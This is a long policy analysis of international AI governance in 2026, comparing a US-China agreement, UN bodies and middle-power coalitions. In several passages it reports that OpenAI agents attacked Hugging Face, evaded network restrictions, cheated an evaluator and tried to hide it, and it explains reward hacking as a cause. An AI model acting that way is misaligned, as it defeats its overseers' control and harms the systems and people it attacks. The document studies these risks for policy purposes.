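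The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council and would at first be its only members. The Council would choose the head of the technical body, and each Council member could veto that body's decisions. Other states would have strong reasons to join. States that joined could trade AI chips under supervision, while non-members that tried to buy them would normally be refused. States that joined would also promise to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop a non-member from building superintelligence. Those efforts would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting a project. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

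Scher and colleagues concede that the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also concede that inspectors might leak secrets and that governments could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers for repression, although they consider such misuse less dangerous than letting a handful of people control a superintelligence. Washington would find it especially hard to give up its lead, because the same low ceiling for both countries would set the leader back further. On nuclear weapons, it is China that has less reason to accept limits, because it has a little over 600 warheads and the United States has more than 5,000, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

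Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Their 2025 estimate relies on comparisons of the two countries' models, whereas Trump gave no method when he claimed in 2026 that the lead was a year or more. Both figures concern the present gap between models, and Scher and colleagues say they don't know how far the frontier is from superintelligence. Even so, their estimate gives some support to Trump's fear about one-sided restraint. They also expect that if only the United States and China stopped, another country's developers would catch up in a couple of years. A deal between the two would therefore be a first step, and it would fail unless nearly everyone else joined.

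Whether the agreement is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely the catastrophe is thought to be, since decades without better general-purpose AI would also slow medical and scientific progress. The draft also becomes harder to apply with time. Scher and colleagues warn that if developers train an AI that can do much of the work of AI research before states adopt the agreement, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require far more intrusive inspections. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and suggest that states begin with smaller steps to build confidence.

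### What Washington and Beijing have done

The two governments have taken a few small steps. The first came in November 2024, when Joe Biden was president and they reached an understanding that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. In 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI became a regular subject of their talks.

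The September summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel could be useful in an episode like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI took a week to trace to its own agents. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, officials in Beijing might have spent that week suspecting the US government, and a quick message could have calmed them. But neither government promised to report every incident, so each can choose what to share. Trump also said straight after the summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

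The next round of the dialogue was due by November, which The Korea Times took to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. The leaders discussed AI there on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate round. China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, while The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. About a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a US government statement that both leaders want people involved in major military decisions made by AI. If Beijing confirms this, the commitment would extend the nuclear understanding to other weapons. It would also be vaguer, because a "major" military decision is harder to identify than the use of a nuclear weapon. Neither government has explained how the commitment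 would work.

Trump's position in Shenzhen was unclear. He told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate rules for safety and would work on them together, according to a Reuters report that CNA cites. The two statements are compatible if he objects to global institutions but would accept similar national rules that the two powers coordinate informally. In that case, a bargain with Beijing is more likely than a UN regulator, and MIRI's two-member council is closer to American policy than it first appears.

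China's stated position is more favourable to international rules. In Shenzhen, Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on Xinhua, the state news agency. His government does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and it has proposed a world AI organisation of its own. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump even with Xi.

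But Xi's reported words include no binding limit on Chinese developers and no offer to allow inspections. A country that is behind also has less to lose if everyone slows down. Beijing gives up little by supporting human control until somebody asks to inspect a Chinese data centre, so its support is weak evidence of what it would accept in a negotiation.

The conflict over chips makes such a negotiation less likely. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November licensing rule, which took effect the day Trump and Xi met. Guo Shan of the research firm Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of talks on AI safety had probably shrunk after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Trump's cabinet was openly divided over export controls, and she said that officials in Beijing did not really know whom to talk to. His party had also just lost both chambers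 of Congress, which made it harder for him to deliver what he promised.

### The states left outside

The main objection to a deal between two governments is that it leaves out most of the people who would suffer if it failed. Guterres said in New Delhi that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries". Under MIRI's draft, a Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and Brazil would have no vote on the rules they applied. The Council would decide which other states, if any, to invite to its discussions.

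The two powers might also reach agreements that leave out the risks other countries care about most. Their most specific shared statements so far concern nuclear weapons and military decisions, which matter greatly to nuclear-armed rivals. Kenya's government may worry more about criminals using a freely available model against its banks, but it has no way to put that on the agenda. Smaller countries already fear that the great powers will settle other matters without consulting them.

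Defenders of a two-party deal can reply that it would also protect states that had no say in it. If nobody builds a model that escapes human control, Kenyans are as safe from it as Americans are. Scher and colleagues add that a small council can change the rules quickly, which matters when the technology changes every few months. They would let the council admit other states with significant power or leverage over some part of AI development. They also point to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which gives a few states a special status and still has 191 parties.

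This is a good answer if the deal is a halt that protects everyone. It is less convincing for the modest arrangements that exist now, because only two governments receive information through the incident channel. If an American AI agent were found on servers in Kenya, the United States would not have promised to tell the Kenyan government.

The nuclear comparison also gives outsiders a stronger claim than the reply allows. A committee of eighteen nations negotiated the treaty, and four states outside the treaty, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, still acquired the bomb. Scher and colleagues believe the world could not survive even one such exception with superintelligence, so an agreement would need the willing cooperation of almost every state able to build it. Some of that cooperation would have to come at the start, because inspectors could not track new chips without access to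 the factories in Taiwan that make most of them. Nor could they control production without the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

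## The view that rules should come through the United Nations

Governments left out of a deal between Washington and Beijing would still have a vote at the United Nations. Supporters of the UN route want its 193 member states to write the rules for frontier AI together, because the harm can reach any of them. Such harm has already reached the UN. Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026) reports that by late September 2026, OpenAI had notified UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, of activity that had targeted the agency's system over 16,000 times. UNCTAD responded by calling for mandatory reporting.

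No single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* points out. A bank in Nairobi could learn from an attack on a bank in Osaka, but only if somebody collects reports from both. Most countries also lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to an earlier report by the panel, summarised in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. They rely on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, so they have more to gain from a shared source of advice than the United States does.

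Supporters also argue that rules made by a few countries lack legitimacy with the rest. A government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to enforce it, and a developer could move its training to a country that never accepted the rule. The United Nations is the only forum that includes nearly every country that an accident could hurt, even though one vote for each state is a rough kind of fairness. San Marino's vote counts as much as India's, and many of the voting governments have never won a free election.

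### A panel of scientists and a yearly meeting

In August 2025 the General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, created two bodies for AI. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted the result without a vote. The table gives the main terms from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
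|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share lessons |
| Participants | 40 experts in a personal capacity, at most two of the same nationality or affiliation | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| Appointment | The secretary-general proposes a list after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members for three years | The Assembly's president picks two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country |
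| Output | An annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs | A meeting of up to two days each year, and a summary by the co-chairs |

Neither body can make rules, and the panel has no power to demand a company's records or run its own tests on a model. UN staff support both bodies within existing resources, and any further support depends on voluntary contributions. The Assembly may decide whether to keep the two bodies at the session that opens in September 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 UN agreement on digital technology.

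The panel and the Dialogue must both leave military AI alone, and this limit became firmer during the negotiations. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft from June 2025, used the phrase "non-military domain" only for the Compact. A United Nations draft from July applied it to both bodies too, and the final text kept that wording. The AI summits also excluded military AI. The boundary is hard to draw because the same model can find software flaws for a bank or an army.

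The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. When the Assembly met to appoint them in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing his role in managing a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the appointments, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of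 artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States had little support, although 72 members recorded no vote, and voting for a panel of advisers commits a government to very little.

Smaller states have had a large part in running the process. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue and were responsible for choosing its main topics and drafting its summary. The UN scheduled the meeting for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a few days after the panel's co-chairs presented their first findings at a UN press briefing. The Assembly had provided for only one formal outcome, the summary by the Dialogue's two chairs, which does not commit any government to anything.

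The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities. These would be the first conclusions that governments themselves had agreed through the Dialogue, but they would not be rules. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reported the panel's July estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, AI would handle tasks about three to six times as complex by the second Dialogue.

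### The panel's warning about control

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel warned that there was no scientific way to guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. It also said that governments need good evidence to regulate well but may get it too late. Companies make this problem worse when they disclose only limited test data.

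In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on the attack on Hugging Face. In it, Bengio named three conditions that can lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal that its developers did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. He said all three had come together in a real system that summer.

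According to the brief, between May and July the agents also got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. Nobody directed the individual steps. The brief contrasts this behaviour with ordinary error, in passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. An AI system that gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more capable, but one that pursues the wrong goal may become more dangerous, because better planning helps it reach that goal.

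Training can produce such goals through reward hacking. Developers reward a model for high scores to get it to do a task well, but the model learns to raise its score in other ways. This explanation fits METR's finding that the agents mainly sought information about how the test was scored.

The panel gives two readings of the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, since network isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring and the response all failed. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better security would fix most of the problem if only the first reading is true, but a more capable agent might get around it if the second is true as well. The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research.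 One incident cannot show how common such goals are, so this incident alone does not support the panel's statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

The brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but makes no recommendations and leaves governments to choose. It also does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. Still, the panel published it ten weeks after the attack ended, which is quick for the UN and much quicker than an annual report.

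### Calls for binding limits and a new institution

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations called on governments to agree binding limits on AI before the end of 2026 (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). They asked for an international ban on AI uses and behaviours too dangerous to allow anywhere. Ten Nobel laureates and several former heads of state signed the appeal. The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not list the limits, but it insists that they be "clear and verifiable", with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

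Governments are going to miss that deadline. The UN's consultations on common understandings are part of the 2027 Dialogue, and Trump was still opposing global rules in November 2026. The campaign's precedents are also mixed. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. Governments could not agree on a treaty on human cloning, so the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005.

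Guterres and the Call for Control have both asked governments to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it would oversee, have also called for international restraint. Earlier in 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. A week before that, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing", if it were possible. Both companies pointed to AI systems that help to build better ones.

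Their chiefs took more modest proposals to the Security Council on 23 September. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models, better ways to verify what they can do, and an international system for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Altman asked for shared ways to measure capabilities and risks, and for secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). None of these measures would give anyone the power to order a developer to slow down.

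Altman did accept that companies should not make the biggest choices alone. "They must be shaped through democratic processes," he said, as reported in Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He also told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can monitor it and keep it safe. This standard is demanding, but it does not specify who would judge the evidence.

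Amodei's proposed ban sounds easy to agree on, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from developing biological weapons by any method. A new agreement would add the most if it put duties on developers, such as testing models before release to see whether they help people make these weapons. Bengio proposed another narrow step, a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. Without a common definition, one country might report every time an agent broke out of a test, while another reported only cases that caused damage.

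Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, agreed on disclosure but was wary of stories that make people fear AI. He thinks the biggest risk is that only a few companies and countries hold powerful AI, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He therefore defended open-source models. This is a problem for a global regulator, because strict controls on who may publish a model could increase that concentration.

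The five permanent members of the Council were divided. France, which had called the meeting, urged states to write rules together within the UN. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls and said that any dialogue must be between governments and based on consensus, 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. China called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms, while the United States rejected global governance. The Council has discussed AI every year since 2023. The Stimson Center, a think-tank in Washington, doubts that a body whose permanent membership reflects the world of 1945 can keep up with the technology.

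### The comparison with the atomic agency

People who want a UN institution for AI often have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind, as Støre did. Its history gives them some encouragement, because it shows that an institution can come before the main rules it later enforces. The agency grew out of an American proposal during the Cold War and began work in 1957, more than a decade before states agreed on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the agency, whereas the United States now opposes a global body for AI.

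The agency's inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and they know how large a discrepancy to look for because they treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. They compare a state's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect removals. These methods would not detect the theft of an AI model, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place. Counting chips would not show what they are used for, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. Uranium also has both civil and military uses, but its enrichment level is a strong clue to which use a state intends. The closest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training, which becomes a less reliable guide as training methods improve.

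A harder problem is that inspection depends on consent. Under the nuclear treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material in return for promised help with civil nuclear power. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civil sites to open. Under a similar system for AI, inspectors could examine Norway thoroughly, but American and Chinese developers only where their governments allowed it. Inspectors would miss most of the danger, because those developers have the most capable models.

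Chatham House, a think-tank in London, doubts that either government would consent. It argues that the United States has no reason to restrict its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. This conclusion is about present conditions and might not hold after a disaster. Inspectors might also need less access than Chatham House assumes if a government could prove facts about its chips without revealing the model that runs on them.

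The agency cannot itself punish anyone. Its board reports a breach to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind all UN members unless one of its five permanent members uses its veto. The board reported North Korea in 1993, but the country left the nuclear treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions were more useful with Iran. They helped bring about the 2015 agreement, which limited Iran's nuclear programme until the United States withdrew in 2018. With AI, the United States and China could each veto a measure against itself. The Council could act against a third country if both agreed, so its power would be strongest against the states least important to frontier AI development.

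An agency that couldn't impose penalties could still be useful. If inspectors whom both sides trusted reported that a laboratory had skipped its tests, other governments could decide whether to keep buying its models.

### China's proposed organisation

In 2025, China proposed a body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Later that year, Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders that the organisation could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", Dawn reported. Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai.

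The organisation was still a proposal then. In September 2026 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, invited other countries to join his government's initiative for global AI governance, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He told the Security Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony.

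This could appeal to governments that worry more about access to AI than about losing control of it. China has also asked the UN's scientific panel to treat help for countries with little AI capacity as a "core issue". But as a source of safety rules, an organisation based in Shanghai would have much the same weakness as an American accord, because one of the two main competitors would host it. The United States would be unlikely to join, and a second organisation would let governments choose whichever had the looser rules.

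### Consensus and the lowest common denominator

Chatham House also warns that UN negotiations tend to remove whatever any government dislikes until everyone can accept the text. The Assembly's 2025 resolution partly supports this. Governments excluded military AI more firmly in later drafts, and they gave the panel no funding of its own and no authority to prescribe policy. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, nevertheless call the resolution a substantive step at a time when consensus was hard to reach.

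The panel's later work supports those who favour the UN route. Under the resolution, governments appoint the scientists but have no role in approving what they write. The panel, which governments created by consensus, published the sentence about safeguards "unravelling", which a UN negotiation would probably never have produced. Chatham House expects that lasting rules may come only after a crisis. In that case, governments would save time if a panel had already defined the problem and officials from nearly every country had discussed it.

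The UN can also adopt treaties without consensus. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly a few days later, and the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

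Majority voting can therefore keep an AI treaty from becoming too weak, but it can't bind the states that vote against it. A treaty negotiated outside the UN couldn't bind them either, so the main obstacle is the leading powers' refusal to agree rather than the UN's procedure. If 120 states adopted strict rules without the United States, they could still decide which models to allow into their own markets. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, urges every country to act immediately by licensing AI developers and shutting out companies that fail basic safety requirements. A government can do both under its own laws, without a UN vote.

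## The view that a coalition of smaller and middle powers should act first

If Norway alone shut out an AI company that skipped its safety tests, the company would lose few customers and Norwegians would lose a useful product. Supporters of a coalition think the company would have more to lose if enough countries acted together. They want a group of willing states to settle on its own rules without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree, or for 193 governments to negotiate a treaty. The group would then use its combined buying power to get AI companies, and in time the leading powers, to accept those rules.

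### The Call for Control

The leaders who signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models are the closest thing to such a group so far. Stubb and Støre launched the call at the UN in New York on 21 September 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Washington. According to Anews, Støre said he was responding to concerns raised by people in the AI companies.

The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland contains three requests. Companies should adopt safety protocols and accept independent evaluation. UN members should explore an international institution for frontier AI. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can use scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.

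It is odd for the leaders to ask companies for protocols that include "mandatory" testing. A test is mandatory only if somebody can penalise a company for skipping it, and the leaders who signed are the people best placed to pass a law allowing such penalties.

They also left the form of the institution open. Stubb prefers a body within the UN system, like the atomic agency, but he told Politico he didn't want anyone to reject the idea just because of the UN label, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take it up, since those groups are more focused. Neither Norway nor Finland belongs to either group, so other governments would have to carry the proposal there.

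Press reports disagree about how many countries signed, partly because they count different things. The official launch list has 22 names, including two Finns and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. It therefore covers 20 countries, the figure given in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). DCNews reported 22 countries, and Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 plus the Commission. The group seems to have grown since the launch. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 countries on 25 September, and at the end of October PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reported more than 30 leaders.

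Eleven of the 20 launch countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. South Africa and Türkiye joined the launch but did not endorse the New Delhi summit declaration, which did not mention the risks of AI, so some governments outside Europe evidently had no objection to a text about AI's dangers.

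The absences matter more for a coalition that wants to use its economic weight. The launch list did not include the United States or China. Stanciuc noted that Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing. Italy, Poland, Brazil and South Korea were not on it either. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission, but only eight of the EU's 27 member states were on the list. Of Europe's five largest economies, only Germany and Spain signed.

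The signatories promised almost nothing about their own conduct. The Hindustan Times pointed out that the Call creates no agency or testing regime, and that governments would still have to negotiate the technical thresholds. It also sets no deadline and no date for a next meeting. A government that signs it can still buy an untested model for its civil service. When an interviewer asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he half conceded the point. He said that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they have when a few companies in a few countries hold the research frontier (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

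The leaders also did not ask anyone to slow down, though Støre said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. Meeting that condition would require a slowdown if the current pace is already too fast, but the Call gives no way to judge whether it is.

### The Paris meeting and Carney's stability body

France had not signed the Call at its launch, but on 9 November Macron held a meeting of his own for about 50 participants, some by video. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they included the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and the US Treasury secretary. Altman, Amodei and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI also took part. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety.

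In it, developers promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, to let independent experts evaluate the models, and to build in ways of interrupting them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Both groups agreed to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents and to put non-sensitive evaluation results in a public repository. In a post quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron said he had secured commitments from everyone.

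Some of these add to the New York text. A shared repository could let a Kenyan regulator read test results that otherwise only the developer and a few institutes would see. A clear rule on cross-border liability could eventually make developers pay for harm in countries where they were never based.

But the Paris commitments are voluntary, whereas the leaders in New York had wanted mandatory tests. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties. The presidency presented the text as the first to unite company commitments behind an international response, although sixteen companies had already made an arguably stronger promise in Seoul to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, added that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, so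 the text might not lead to common rules.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called the lack of global governance on AI an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). He has also proposed a technology stability body. Its name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the banking crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018.

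The Financial Stability Board has no treaty and cannot give orders. Central banks, finance ministries and regulators agree on standards there, write them into their own countries' rules and review one another's progress. Each year the board also names the banks whose collapse would endanger the whole system, and those banks must hold extra capital. A counterpart for AI might name the developers whose models could do catastrophic harm, and national regulators could then require extra tests of those models. It could start work quickly because no parliament would have to ratify a treaty.

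The financial board works, however, because its members already supervise the banks. American regulators sit on it and can make its standards binding on Wall Street. Few governments have an AI regulator with powers close to a central bank's, and a board without the United States would have no member that supervises OpenAI or Anthropic in their home country. Each member could still control what those companies sell in its own country.

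### Market access as pressure

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr argued for using that control in a commentary for Project Syndicate, which PYMNTS summarised in October 2026. They propose that middle powers make access to their combined market depend on safety requirements, including mandatory testing before release and independent audits. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states as countries that could do this. These countries together produce a little under a third of the world's output, though several of the largest were not part of the Call when it was launched.

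Suppose a firm earns 100 a year, 25 of it in the coalition's countries, and would lose that 25 if it refused the tests. It will accept the tests if they cost it less than 25 a year, unless it has a cheaper alternative or somebody punishes it for complying.

| Situation | Cost of complying | Cost of leaving | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm sells one model everywhere | 10 | 25 | Comply everywhere |
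| The firm can make a separate version for the coalition | 4 | 25 | Comply for that version only |
| The firm's home government adds a penalty of 20 for complying | 30 | 25 | Leave |
| Countries worth 17 to the firm quit the coalition | 10 | 8 | Leave |

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules to other countries the Brussels effect. One of her conditions for it is that a company finds it impractical to make different products for different markets. AI partly meets this condition. A company can easily change a chatbot's privacy settings for Europe, but customers everywhere may be using the same underlying model. If an auditor in Brussels finds that the model helps people make biological weapons, the finding also applies to the model customers use in Texas.

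The firm could instead sell the coalition last year's model, fully tested, and offer its newest one elsewhere. People in the coalition would then have a weaker product, and somebody abroad could still use the untested model to attack them. Companies do sometimes hold products back. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new image-capable Llama model in the EU, because it found European regulation too unpredictable.

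The cost of complying also depends on the firm's rivals. If a test delays a worldwide release by three months and a competitor takes the firm's customers, the firm might lose far more than the auditor's fee. The coalition therefore has reason to apply the same rule to every company that sells in its market, including Chinese ones. A firm would then lose fewer customers by testing, and might welcome a rule that stopped its competitors from skipping tests. A competitor that stayed out of the coalition's market could still release sooner elsewhere.

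Retaliation by the home government is harder to deal with. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which would have fallen mostly on American technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Canada acted alone, and a coalition could spread the harm from American tariffs among its members. But Washington can choose which members to punish, and would probably pick those that depend on it most.

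Even a very large coalition may fall apart if the United States leaves. Over 130 countries backed a 15 percent minimum tax on large companies in 2021. A former chief of staff of the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that brokered the agreement, writes in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that it unravelled after Trump withdrew the United States. She still wants governments to take up the Finnish and Norwegian proposal, and points out that governments quickly founded the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and a task force against money laundering in 1989. The United States backed both bodies, so they are better evidence of how fast governments can move than of what they can do against American opposition.

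LaForge and Orr also propose that the middle powers jointly fund safety research institutions, share testing facilities and monitor incidents together. They want a joint agenda and clear red lines ready for the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027. Shared facilities would make it more practical to require testing as a condition of market access, since a small country can't easily demand a test it has no means of assessing.

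### The European law

The EU already sets conditions of this kind for access to its market. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in South Korea's law, falls into this category. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

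The Commission can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious problem, it can require changes, restrict sales or order the model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the 100 in the example is turnover, the biggest fine for a breach is 3, so a firm that would have to spend 10 on compliance might prefer to pay the fine. A ban from the EU market would cost the firm everything it earns there, which could be many times the fine. The law's force therefore depends on whether developers believe the Commission would order a leading model off the market, at the expense of every European business that uses it.

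Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks politicians should use these powers before they look for new ones. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the American government to enforce the European law and existing laws against hacking, with fines in the billions or prison for company chiefs. In his view, society is losing control of the companies rather than of the technology. This is a fair criticism of a Call whose signatories include the president of the Commission, though it is less fair to Kenya or Australia, which have no such law to enforce.

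The Act also leaves gaps that enforcement alone wouldn't close. A developer can release a model without first getting the Commission's approval, and it runs most of the tests itself. The Act does not apply to AI used only for military or national security purposes. Its duties concern models placed on the European market, so they offer only weak protection against accidents during a developer's own tests, such as the July attack on Hugging Face.

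Still, a coalition could build on the law. Canada, South Korea or Brazil could use their ordinary laws to adopt the same conditions and accept the Commission's evaluations instead of running their own. Each country that did so would give developers more to lose by refusing, without requiring more tests from them. A developer that already complied in Europe would have little reason to object.

### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

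Some advocates want the middle powers to do much more than set conditions for selling AI. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these countries sign a binding agreement to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building AI far more capable than people.

Proponents start from what middle powers can expect if the race continues. Developers might lose control of a superintelligence, in which case everyone suffers. One of the two leading powers might keep control of it and dominate the rest, or the two might go to war to prevent that. Even an ally of the winner would depend entirely on the winner's goodwill. On this view, staying out of the dispute does not lead to a good outcome for a middle power.

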